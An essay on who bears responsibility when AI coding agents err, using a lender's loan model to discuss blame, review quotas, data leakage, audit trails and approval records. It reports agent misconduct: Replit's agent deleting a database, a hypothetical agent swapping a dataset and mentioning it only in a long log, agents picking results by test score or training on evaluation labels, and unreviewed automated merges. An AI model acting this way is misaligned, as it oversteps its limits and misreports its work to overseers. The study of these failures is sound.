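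The recommendations on validation bear most directly on the lender's mistake. The Federal Reserve recommends that a bank normally validate a model, including the choice of data, before first using it, and apply the same principles to data from outside suppliers. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. An analyst who approved a plan for a model they had requested would not meet that description.

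The guidance also recommends comparing a model's predictions with what later happens. At the lender, the comparison could reveal that many accepted borrowers with poor scores were repaying their loans, some a month late. It could not show directly whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

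## Is it fair to hold the approver responsible?

The law does not settle whether the analyst who clicked "approve" deserves blame, and the lender could dismiss them over a mistake for which no court would hold them liable. A short argument suggests that blaming the approver is often unfair:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it.
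2. People who approve long generated code often have too little control or knowledge.
3. So people who approve long generated code often do not deserve blame for what it does.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disagrees has to show that a premise is false or that the approver is responsible in some way that doesn't involve deserving blame.

### Control and knowledge

*Owning Decisions*, an article about AI that supports human decisions, treats knowledge and control as preconditions for fair blame. Few people would blame a driver for harm caused when the brakes fail without warning, or a nurse who harms a patient by injecting the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle, because the driver can't control the car and the nurse doesn't know the label is wrong. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives a fuller version of these conditions, in which a responsible person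 knows the particular facts surrounding the action, decides freely and can choose among suitable alternatives.

Control and knowledge both come in degrees. The lender's analyst could have refused the plan or asked for a different dataset, so they had considerable control over whether the agent trained that model, but they knew much less about what they were approving. Lemkin was in the opposite position when Replit's agent deleted his database, because he knew what he wanted to prevent but had no way to prevent it. The analyst's excuse has to rest mainly on ignorance, which is often a weaker excuse than lack of control, since people can sometimes find out what they need to know by asking.

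### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from how people normally assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine has a fault. The manual gives the operator control by explaining what to expect. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

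Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement because their behaviour depends partly on what they encounter after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from video images which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible. He argues that society must then either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

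The argument also has to assume that the machine itself cannot be responsible. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* challenges this assumption, but blaming the coding agent would do little to help the refused applicant.

Two of Matthias's observations fit coding agents well. When a program writes another program, machine-generated code comes between the programmer and the product. An agent also often acts where its maker cannot see it, so the maker may learn of a fault much later, if at all. In the lender's case, the toolmaker did not know that its agent was choosing a loan dataset.

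The analyst is harder to excuse on these grounds. Nobody asked the vehicle's operator to approve the route, whereas the analyst received a plan and had time to ask about it. The analyst could also have inspected the faulty part. Matthias's strongest examples involve neural networks, whose stored information nobody can read directly, but a training script is text and a dataset may have documentation. The agent's reasons for choosing the dataset may have been obscure, but somebody had decided what "default" meant in it and could have written that down.

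### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

It can also be hard to hold anyone responsible for software that doesn't learn. Groups and companies produce most software, so no individual may seem to have contributed enough to deserve blame. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem of "many hands" in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine involved in deaths and injuries at several hospitals. She also warned that people treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and that companies own software without accepting liability for it.

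Many people contributed to the lender's pipeline, too. The dataset's compiler can say that nobody had to use it for lending, the toolmaker can say that the user approved the plan, and the analyst can say that the agent recommended the data. All of these statements may be true, but the applicant has still been refused a loan.

Blame can also fall on one person instead of being shared. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may blame a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people behind it.

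Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but they had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* reported on its front page that human error was the main cause.

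Elish accepts that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse, but she objects to blaming only them, because that overlooks the people who designed the control room and set the working conditions. An approval request that shows only a dataset's name, row count and training cost is like a control panel without its most important gauge.

The comparison is limited because the operators had to interpret many alarms at once during an emergency, while the analyst was reading a single plan with no time limit. The crumple zone better describes someone who faces a stream of permission prompts and takes the blame for the one bad command among them.

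### Approving more than anyone can understand

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, turn the problem of the overloaded approver into a definition. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises them as the one who makes it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what the decision involves and how it could go wrong. A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision *D* if *D* happened and nobody had both:

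Occurred(*D*) and, for every *E*, not (Authority(*E*, *D*) and Capacity(*E*, *D*))

Whether a responsibility vacuum arises depends on how many decisions need approval in a given time and how many a person can properly check. If reviewers can keep up, they can understand each change. But agents can work in parallel, so the number of decisions can grow almost without limit, while the capacity to check them grows only if the organisation adds people or time. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once the ratio of decisions to checking capacity passes some threshold, reviewers stop examining the work and approve it because the automated tests have passed. More tests can make this worse by giving reviewers more passing results to look at instead of the code.

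A rough calculation shows how low *H* may be. For *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who spent a median of about three hours a week reviewing code. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a hidden defect took an average of 10.8 minutes per task, including time spent working with the agent. At that pace, three hours a week would be enough for about 17 short functions, which an agent can write in a morning.

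Romanchuk and Bondar derive their result from assumptions, without measurements, so the sudden change they predict may be a gradual decline. Their definition also applies to one decision at a time. Someone may have decided how many agents to run and how many reviewers to employ, even if nobody can answer for a particular approval. The remedies they discuss are to slow the agents down, to make someone responsible for a whole batch or system, or to let the system act alone and treat the results as the organisation's liability. All three are decisions for managers, who can make them without understanding the code.

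### When ignorance is no excuse

The most common reply to a plea of ignorance is that the person should have known. A doctor who prescribes penicillin without reading a patient's allergy record may not know that it is dangerous, but is at fault for not knowing. The same can be true of an approver who had a reason to check something and could have done so with reasonable effort. The analyst had a reason, because the model would affect people's loans, and looking up the definition of default might have taken a few minutes. If the documentation defined the term, the analyst was probably to blame for not knowing it. If there was no documentation, the analyst might still deserve criticism for using undocumented data.

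Some philosophers apply a stricter test, under which ignorance is culpable only if the person knowingly neglected to find out. An analyst who never wondered what "default" meant would not be culpable under this test. It avoids blaming people for thoughts that never occurred to them, but it also excuses people more the less they think about what they are doing. For someone whose job includes building models, it seems fairer to ask what a conscientious person in the same job would have thought to check.

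That standard should not be too strict. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of 71 tasks with a hidden defect. They produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 tasks, and misread it in five of those. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a member's bill ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Most of the people who missed defects had looked in the wrong place, so it would be wrong to accuse them of not trying.

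Participants did better once they had seen how often they failed. They fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first half of the experiment, then saw the results for their first three solutions and fixed 51.4% in the second half. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Still, someone who has watched an agent make a certain kind of mistake has a weaker excuse for not looking for it next time.

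Another reply traces responsibility to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but could have decided not to drink before driving. Similarly, an approver who could not understand the code when the request appeared may have chosen to delegate the work. Danaher (2022) says in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that most proposed solutions to the responsibility gap connect the machine's actions to people in a similar way. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, for example, compares using an autonomous machine to supervising other people. Supervisors can be responsible for work they direct even if they do not control each action.

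Tracing only works if the earlier choice was itself at fault. Asking a coding agent to build a model that will decide who gets a loan, with no plan for anyone to examine the data, may well be careless, although using a coding agent is no more careless in itself than hiring an assistant. The person must also have been able to foresee this kind of harm when they made the choice. Someone who lets an agent search for public data can expect it to find unsuitable data now and then, even if they can't predict what will be wrong with the data.

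### Owing answers without deserving blame

People can owe an explanation for something that was not their fault. The lender's head of credit risk should be able to tell the applicant why the model rejected their application, even if the dataset's documentation had misled everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing on who must pay for harm overlooks other useful forms of responsibility, and names Nissenbaum as one of those who emphasise accountability.

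People also hold each other responsible in everyday life by demanding reasons, as *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes. *Find the Gap* argues for demanding reasons from the people behind an AI system so that they act more responsibly in future. Under this approach, the lender would ask the analyst why they accepted the dataset, and might then require every plan to define its labels. It would not first have to prove that the analyst deserved punishment.

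A duty to answer does place a burden on the approver. An analyst who can say only that the agent recommended the data has told the applicant almost nothing, so anyone who expects to answer for a model should get the reasons for its main choices before approving it. Employers could also misuse the duty by demanding an explanation and then disciplining the approver as if fault had been proved.

Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As Danaher summarises the argument, there is no gap if responsibility can be traced to some person. If it cannot, nobody is a fitting target for blame, so the demand to blame someone was mistaken and again nothing is missing. Tigard is right that wanting a culprit does not mean there is one. But in the second case, he accepts the situation that worried Matthias, in which a machine does harm and nobody is to blame, and denies only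 that this leaves a gap.

How much this matters depends on what the victim lacks. Danaher cites a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that distinguishes between having nobody to blame for a harm, nobody to explain it and nobody to pay for it. The report also describes two gaps that can arise before any harm occurs, when nobody has a duty to prevent it or nobody makes a habit of taking responsibility. The lender could explain the refusal, reconsider the application and pay compensation without identifying anyone to blame.

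Danaher thinks that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when they face a tragic choice, in which every option violates some moral obligation. For example, a doctor may have to decide which of two patients gets the only ventilator, and letting a machine decide could spare the doctor some of the burden. Lending involves a milder conflict of this kind, since a stricter model turns away people who would have repaid and a looser one leaves more people with debts they cannot pay. But finding out what a column in a dataset means involves no such conflict, so Danaher's reason for welcoming a gap does not apply to it.

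### Experiments on blame and delegation

Whom people blame is a separate question from who deserves blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports a study in the United States, Japan and Germany that used a story about an autonomous weapon committing a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it.

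This seems to conflict with Elish's account, in which the human takes too much of the blame. However, a human has less chance to do something wrong when a weapon selects its own target than when an agent asks permission first. Newspaper readers in 1979 also had official statements that pointed to the operators, while participants in an experiment do not. People may blame an approver more than the humans in the weapon story simply because the approver said yes.

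Delegation can also change how the person giving the instructions behaves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Other groups had a machine report for them, either by giving it explicit rules, choosing its training data, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit. Only 12% to 16% of those who used the dial were honest. Cheating also rose among those who chose the training data, though less sharply.

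The dial let people profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. The results are a reason not to treat a vague request as an excuse. If an analyst asks for "the highest score you can get" and deliberately avoids asking how the agent got it, they have partly chosen not to know. The results don't show that users of coding agents are dishonest, because the game made cheating easy and profitable and had no obvious victim.

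### The agent swaps the dataset and reports it only in a log

Suppose the analyst approved a plan that named a well-documented dataset. The download failed, and the agent trained the model on a different one. It recorded the change in a log thousands of lines long, but its final summary gave only the test score.

The analyst had no control over the swap and had approved something else. The swap was in the log, but a reasonable person does not read thousands of lines to check whether an agent kept to an agreed plan. The analyst is therefore not to blame for the swap. The toolmaker may be, if it could have made the agent stop or put the change in the summary. It could have expected agents to sometimes replace data that failed to load, even though it could not have predicted this particular substitution.

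Somebody at the lender should have confirmed which data the model was trained on before using it to assess real applicants. If that was the analyst's job, they may be at fault for skipping the check, though not for approving the pipeline earlier.

### The user turns approvals off

A user who switches off permission prompts knows that the agent will act without asking, though not what it will do. Because they gave up control knowingly, their responsibility can reasonably be traced back to that choice. Having another program evaluate the agent's work does not obviously remove the user's responsibility either. Farrag and Saber examine a setting in Cursor that lets an agent approve code changes according to criteria the user has set. They argue that, on an ordinary reading of the contract, the user remains responsible for evaluating the changes.

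Turning off the approval prompts can still be sensible. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, so a user who relies on a good check may be taking more care than one who clicks through every request. The risk depends largely on what the agent can access. It is small if the agent works on a copy of the data, but letting the agent run freely with a password that can delete customer records is reckless. If the agent deleted those records, the user would deserve most of the blame, unless the toolmaker had described the setting as safe for such work.

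It would also be unfair to blame the analyst for the lender's wrong refusals on the ground that the permission prompts were off. A prompt would not have revealed how the compiler defined "default", so turning the prompts off did not contribute to the refusals.

### A novice cannot read the code

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the six beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. The groups are small, but the difference is in the expected direction. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. One participant knew what the code should produce but did not fully understand how it worked, so they accepted it and ran the tests.

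Blaming a novice for missing an error in code they cannot read makes little sense. Requiring an expert to check everything would also defeat the purpose of many of these tools. Matthias makes a similar point about a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist: if an expert were available to check each result, nobody would need the machine.

But novices usually know that they can't read code, and they can decide what to use the code for. A novice doesn't need an expert to build a film recommender for friends, but one who uses unread code to refuse loans has put other people at risk and should have asked for help. If an employer gave a novice the task knowing that they couldn't check the result, the employer is more to blame. A toolmaker that advertises to people who can't program also has little reason to blame them for not reviewing the code.

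An approver who can't program can still find some mistakes. A loan officer who has never written Python may know better than an engineer that lenders define default in different ways. Being unable to read the code would excuse the officer for missing a bug in the training script, but not for failing to ask how the pipeline defines a term they use every day.

### An employer's quota makes review impossible

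Suppose the lender expects the analyst to approve 60 changes a day and allows two hours for it, or two minutes per change. At 10.8 minutes per check, the analyst could properly check about 11 and would have to approve the other 49 on trust or miss the quota.

The analyst has authority over each change but lacks the capacity to understand it, a situation Romanchuk and Bondar call a "responsibility vacuum". Whoever set the quota controlled the number of changes and could have calculated that the quota left too little time for review, so they deserve most of the blame for an error that proper review would have caught. Some of the developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues expect human review of AI-generated code to remain necessary for legal and organisational accountability. If the schedule makes that review impossible, the reviewer is mainly there to take the blame, a position Elish calls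 a "moral crumple zone".

The analyst should still tell the managers that the quota leaves no time for review, spend what time there is on the riskiest changes, and refuse anything plainly dangerous. They should not tell colleagues they checked changes that they merely let through. How much more we can demand of them depends on what they would lose by refusing. An analyst who could easily have objected but said nothing shares the blame, while one who objected and was told to keep approving or lose their job deserves very little of it.

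## What can the generated code and logs prove?

When the refused applicant complains, someone has to establish what data the model was trained on and whether the agent changed anything after the analyst clicked "approve". The lender may have three kinds of evidence: the code the agent wrote, a run log and a session record. The run log contains whatever the code recorded as it ran, such as times, row counts and scores. The session record contains the agent's messages, searches and commands, along with their results.

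### Reading the lender's script

Without its import lines, the agent's script might look like this:

```python
loans = load_dataset("example-publisher/past-loans", split="train").to_pandas()  # 1
loans = loans.dropna()                                           # 2
X = loans[["income", "loan_amount", "credit_score"]]             # 3
y = loans["default"]                                             # 4
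X = StandardScaler().fit_transform(X)                            # 5
X_known, X_held, y_known, y_held = train_test_split(
    X, y, random_state=7, test_size=0.2)                         # 6
model = LogisticRegression().fit(X_known, y_known)               # 7
print(roc_auc_score(y_held, model.predict_proba(X_held)[:, 1]))  # 8
```

An auditor who reads Python can learn a lot from this code. Line 1 names the source of the data, and line 2 removes every row with a missing value. Lines 3 and 4 pick the columns the model uses and the column it predicts. Line 5 rescales the columns to have the same average and spread. Line 6 sets aside a fifth of the borrowers for testing, line 7 trains the model, and line 8 prints its test score. This score, the AUC, is the chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores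 1.

A reader can find two faults without running the code. Line 1 does not specify a version, so the same script may download different data next month. Line 5 calculates averages from all the borrowers, including those that line 6 sets aside for testing, so information from the test data reaches the training process.

Line 2 is harder to judge. It checks every column, even those the model never uses. If one column holds a co-borrower's income and is empty for people who borrowed alone, line 2 deletes all of those people's rows. The code shows the rule but not how many rows it removed.

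The 7 in line 6 is a seed, a number that determines which borrowers the random split puts in the test data. The agent may have picked 7 arbitrarily, or it may have tried ten seeds and kept the one with the best score.

| Question | Code | Run log | Session record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did scaling come before the split? | Yes, line 5 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Which version did line 1 download? | Shows only that the script fixed no version | If the script recorded a version | If the agent looked it up |
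| How many borrowers did line 2 remove? | No | If the script recorded row counts | If the agent counted them |
| Did the agent try other seeds or models? | No | If it kept a log of every run | Yes, if complete |
| Why this dataset, and which ones did the agent reject? | No | No | Searches, results and any stated reasons |
| Did this script produce the model in use? | No | If it links the model file to the script | Commands that created the file |
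| What does "default" mean? | Only the column's name | No | If the agent opened the documentation |

This script prints a single number, so a reader could answer almost none of these questions from its run log. The script also never saves the model, so some other code must have created the file the lender uses.

The auditor could run the script again and compare the result with the model in use. This can work well if the data are the same. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), a test of coding agents described below, retrained some of the delivered models from scratch and got the original scores to within about 0.0002. But if the publisher has changed the loan data since, a mismatch would not show whether the lender had used a different script or an earlier version of the data.

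The reasons an agent gives in a session record also need careful reading, because they are generated text and may not explain its choices. Luo and colleagues asked Agent Laboratory to justify its choice of datasets, but it mostly picked the first four on the list.

A mistake in the record may also not have made it into the result. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analyses, experts examined 32 cases in which an agent continued an analysis it should have stopped. In 17 cases, the agent drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action in its final report. In the other 15, it left out the invalid figure or used an alternative that the experts accepted.

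### An automated auditor with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how much code and logs help an auditor. They checked research projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for four faults: unsuitable test datasets, data leakage, misleading measures of success, and reporting only the experiments with the best test results. For each fault they assembled 200 cases, half with the fault and half without. Some faults were rare, so they added them by hand. To create leakage, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the logs to match.

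The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a checklist. It classified 51.4% of cases correctly when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% when also given the logs and code. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faulty projects it flagged with the share of its flags that were correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. Accuracy improved most for leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%.

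Even with all the evidence, the auditor missed about 22% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. When faults are less common than in the test, a larger share of the flagged projects will be sound. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a fault, an auditor with these error rates would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900. Only about 22% of the flagged projects would have a fault, so a person would need to check each one before concluding that it was faulty.

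The auditor raised the most false alarms about the choice of datasets, wrongly flagging 42% of the sound projects. Code can show fairly directly whether test rows entered the training data, but whether a dataset suits a task is partly a matter of judgement. The lender's dispute is closer to the problem of dataset choice.

The experiment can't show whether the logs or the code helped more, because the auditor always received them together. A newer model would probably do better. Faults added by hand may be easier to spot than natural ones.

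Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used language models to look for mistakes in test tasks for agents and found a smaller benefit from also giving the models an agent's program and results. Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of 12 confirmed defects from the task files alone, and 11 with the extra evidence. On a second set of tasks, the extra evidence helped some models but not others.

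### How static analysis finds data leakage

Static analysis examines a program without running it. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a static analysis tool that looks for three forms of leakage. In overlap leakage, some test rows are also in the training data. In multi-test leakage, someone uses the same test data repeatedly to choose between models, so the winner's score is partly luck. Preprocessing leakage occurs when the code calculates something from the training and test rows together, as line 5 of the lender's script does.

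The tool tracks each data table through the program. It treats operations that handle one row at a time as safe and those that combine rows, such as averaging, as suspicious. It identifies which tables share rows and which data trained and tested each model. In the lender's script, the scaler combines all the rows, and its output goes into both the training and the test data, so the tool should report preprocessing leakage. It would ignore line 2 because it treats removing rows as harmless.

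Yang and colleagues tested the tool on 100 notebooks, documents that mix code with its results. Of its 41 reports, 40 were correct, but it missed 19 of the 59 real problems. They then ran it on 107,603 public GitHub notebooks, and it reported leakage in 29.6% of them. On average, 293 lines of code separated the source of preprocessing leakage from the place where the program used the training data, which helps explain why reviewers miss this kind of leakage.

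Leakage is also common in published research. Roth (2026) reports in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* that a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan had found 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

This kind of analysis can't detect leakage that depends on what the data mean. Suppose the dataset's compiler updated "credit_score" after borrowers missed payments. The column would then partly reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict, so the model would score well in testing but do worse on new applicants, who haven't yet had a chance to miss a payment. Nothing in the script would look wrong. The tool also can't detect that the agent used the same test data in an earlier version of the script.

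### The most visible fault matters least

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used 2,047 datasets to measure how much different mistakes raise a model's score. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) ran 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets. Both compared a faulty procedure with a correct one on the same data.

| Fault | Average rise in AUC | Where an auditor could find it |
|---|---|---|
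| Scaling before the split | About zero (Sharma); 0.005 at most (Roth) | Code |
| Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data | 0.015 (Sharma) | Data, or the code that copied them |
| Using all the labels to select columns before the split | 0.019 (Sharma) | Code |
| Replacing each category with its average label before the split | 0.024 (Sharma) | Code |
| Choosing the model with the best test score | 0.040 (Roth) | Code if it contains every attempt, otherwise the session record |
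| Choosing the best of ten seeds | 0.045 (Roth) | Session record or a complete run log |

Line 5 of the lender's script is a mistake, but correcting it would hardly change the score, so it almost certainly doesn't explain the model's good result. The seed could matter more, although Roth found that its effect disappeared once a dataset had about 5,000 rows.

Replacing categories with averages is a realistic risk in lending, where an agent might replace each postcode with the share of its borrowers who defaulted. If a postcode has only two borrowers and one of them is in the test data, the average reveals much about whether that borrower defaulted. In Sharma's experiment, this leak raised the AUC by 0.059 when each category had about two rows and by 0.006 when it had about fifty. Sharma used an artificial category unrelated to the outcome, so all of the improvement was false.

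Choosing by test score is hard to detect afterwards because the chosen script looks the same however the agent picked it. To test for it, Luo and colleagues gave each of two systems five finished experiments to choose from. The experiments that did best in training and validation initially had the best test scores too. The researchers then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. After the reversal, the AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, up from 0%. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

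### Checks on code written by agents

Agents seem to have learned some leakage from the code they were trained on. *SemPipes* (2026) gives examples of agent-written pipelines that join the training and test data before scaling them or filling in missing values. This is common in code for Kaggle competitions, where people want a high score on one fixed test set. The paper doesn't estimate how often agents do this.

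The study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka provides a rate for one task. Agents had to improve a model that predicts late flights, under rules about which data they could train on. The researchers traced the flow of data through every delivered script and read each script that the trace flagged. In 10 of 312 runs, the agent had trained on labels reserved for evaluation or calculated features from the batch of flights it was scoring. These 10 runs included the seven highest scores, and excluding all 10 lowered the best AUC from 0.829 to 0.770. Across this and their related experiments, the researchers cleared seven flagged scripts after reading them, four of which had been flagged because of errors in the trace. A lender that picks the best of many attempts therefore has a good reason to check the winning script first.

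Such checks can miss a wrong description of the data. In the same study, the instructions described one column as the scheduled departure time, but it held the actual departure time, which nobody would know when making a forecast. An auditor with only the scripts and the instructions would have had no reason to question the column. The error did not affect the comparison between agents, since they all had the same data.

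*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents avoid such columns when predicting which hospital patients will die. The prediction had to be possible on admission, but the data included facts that hospitals record later, such as the length of the stay. Without a specific instruction, two current models, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra, used later facts in all 10 of their runs. When told to use only what was known on admission, they did so in none of 10. Two older models given a similar instruction still used later facts, one in 9 of 10 runs and the other in 4 of 10.

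The check that worked traced each column back to its source and determined when that information became available, whereas a filter for suspicious column names failed. The tracing check rejects any new column whose source the agent has not declared, but it can fail if a declaration is false. To check "credit_score" in this way, the lender would need the date of each score, which the publisher may not have supplied.

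Language models can also look for leakage, with more false alarms. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) used a small model to check code against 66 prepared questions. In human-labelled notebooks, it found every case of preprocessing leakage, but only 65% of its reports were correct. It found 18% of the multi-test leakage and none of the overlap leakage. On code from published papers, only 5 of its 21 most serious warnings were valid.

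Human review of the flags can remove false alarms but can't find breaches the detectors missed. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of 1,020 AI-written programs for breaches of the prompt's rules, though most of those rules didn't concern leakage. The researchers confirmed 22 of the 24 flags, but they don't treat the audit as proof that the other programs were free of breaches.

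Some tools try to stop leakage earlier. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) presents a code editor extension that finds the three forms of leakage in notebooks and rewrites the code. Roth goes further with a library that blocks training on data it has not split itself and allows only one final test on each set of test data. An agent could still get around this by starting a new session and splitting the data again. Nobody has yet tested whether the library reduces mistakes.

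### What different records guarantee

An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets an outsider reconstruct what happened, who did it and on what basis. Ordinary logs make a weak audit trail because whoever controls them can usually change them. Luo and colleagues, for example, edited logs to match the faults they had added.

A hash, a short string calculated from a file, helps with this problem because it changes if even one character of the file changes. If the lender had recorded the hash of the loan data when it trained the model, it could later show that a particular copy was the one it used. It would also need to keep that copy, since nobody can rebuild a dataset from its hash. The hash would not show what "default" meant or whether the lender had permission to use the data.

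Specifying a version in line 1 makes the script download that version each time, as long as the publisher keeps it available.

Experiment trackers, such as MLflow and Weights & Biases, record the settings, data, code version and scores of each training run. They are the most convenient way to find out how many models the agent tried, if every run used the tracker and nobody deleted the failed runs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that these tools serve developers and usually omit who approved a change and why.

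Their own design puts technical events and people's decisions in a single log. An entry might record that someone registered a dataset, with its version, origin, number of rows and, optionally, its hash. Other entries record training runs, evaluations and approvals. Each entry also contains a hash calculated from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

hash(*n*) = SHA-256(entry(*n*), hash(*n* − 1))

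SHA-256 is a standard method of calculating hashes. If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches, which reveals the change. But someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 40 onwards, or delete the latest entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. To guard against this, the lender could regularly send the newest hash to an outside organisation. Ojewale and colleagues suggest strengthening the log with outside timestamping and digital signatures.

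The chain protects entries only after someone has written them. It can't show that an entry was true or that the agent recorded everything it did. If the agent swapped the dataset without registering the new one, the log would be intact but wrong. Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that the log establishes the order of events, not that one caused another. It could show that training began a minute after the analyst's approval, but not how carefully the analyst had read the plan.

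### Is disclosing the code enough, or even necessary?

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to hold someone accountable for an automated decision. Disclosure may not be sufficient because even experts can't always predict a program's behavior from its code, and the published code may not be the code that ran. Machine learning makes prediction from code harder because the model's rule comes from the data, so the lender's script contains no rule about who gets a loan.

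The lender may not need to disclose its model, because cryptography offers other kinds of proof. Before assessing any applicants, the lender could publish a cryptographic commitment to its model, which hides the model but prevents the lender from swapping it later. It could then use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to prove that the committed model produced the applicant's score. The applicant would then know that the lender had not invented a special rule for them.

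However, this would not help with the applicant's complaint. The lender could prove that it had applied the same model to everyone, and the model would still have learned to treat late payers as defaulters. Cryptography can also prove that a model has some other property, but only if someone has thought to specify it.

The code, by contrast, would give the applicant's expert a starting point. Line 1 names the dataset and line 4 names the column, so the expert could look up how the dataset's compiler defined "default". The lender could still claim that it had used a different script, but it would then have to produce that script. Code and logs can contain trade secrets and personal data, but the lender can limit their exposure by showing the material to an independent auditor or a court instead of publishing it.

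Code can also clarify a disagreement without settling it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka published every script with their verdicts and reasons. In one borderline case, an agent had trained a second model to tell evaluation flights from training flights, and used it to give some training flights more weight. The researchers allowed this because no evaluation labels had reached the training process. Someone who reads the script can see what the agent did, but may still think the rule should not allow it.

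## Do approval records show that a person decided?

Code and logs can help establish what an agent did, but not whether a person decided to allow it. For that, an investigator would look at the approval record. Companies also show these records to auditors as evidence that a second person examined a change.

### What GitHub stores for an approval

GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* describes the record GitHub keeps when somebody approves a pull request. The record contains the reviewer's account, the state "APPROVED", the time and the exact version of the code. Reviewers must write a comment to request changes, but not to approve. Nobody can delete a review after submitting it. The record doesn't show which files the reviewer opened or what they understood.

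A program can submit an approval if it has an access token with permission to write to pull requests. If the token belongs to the analyst, the record names the analyst.

Suppose the lender keeps its training script on GitHub and the analyst approved it there. The record would identify the exact script but not the exact data, because the script doesn't specify a version of the dataset. The record would also be the same whether the analyst had spent an hour reading the dataset's documentation or never opened it.

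*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reports the same limits in the histories of 29,585 pull requests involving coding agents, mostly from mid-2025. A 30-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review look identical in these data. Automated accounts merged 54 of the pull requests, adding the changes to the shared code. A person had reviewed 33 of them first, so the account only carried out that person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, and the histories do not show whether a person had set up automatic merging or an agent had acted on its own.

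Written comments can fill some of the gaps, but people often don't leave any. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that a manual inspection of 717 agent-written pull requests found no visible reason for 33.1% of the rejections. Even when people take part, they may not check the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which people often steered the agent instead of independently reviewing its code.

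### 71 approvals at Bashi AI

Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software for credit funds. Manji is its technical lead. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protected their confidential documents, so it was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of a company's controls over its customers' data. Bashi AI planned to use GitHub approvals as part of its evidence.

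The engineering team was Manji and two engineers, who all used agents. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one coordinated the work and merged changes, and another reviewed the engineers' changes and submitted approvals. None of the agents had its own GitHub account, so Manji's sessions used Manji's.

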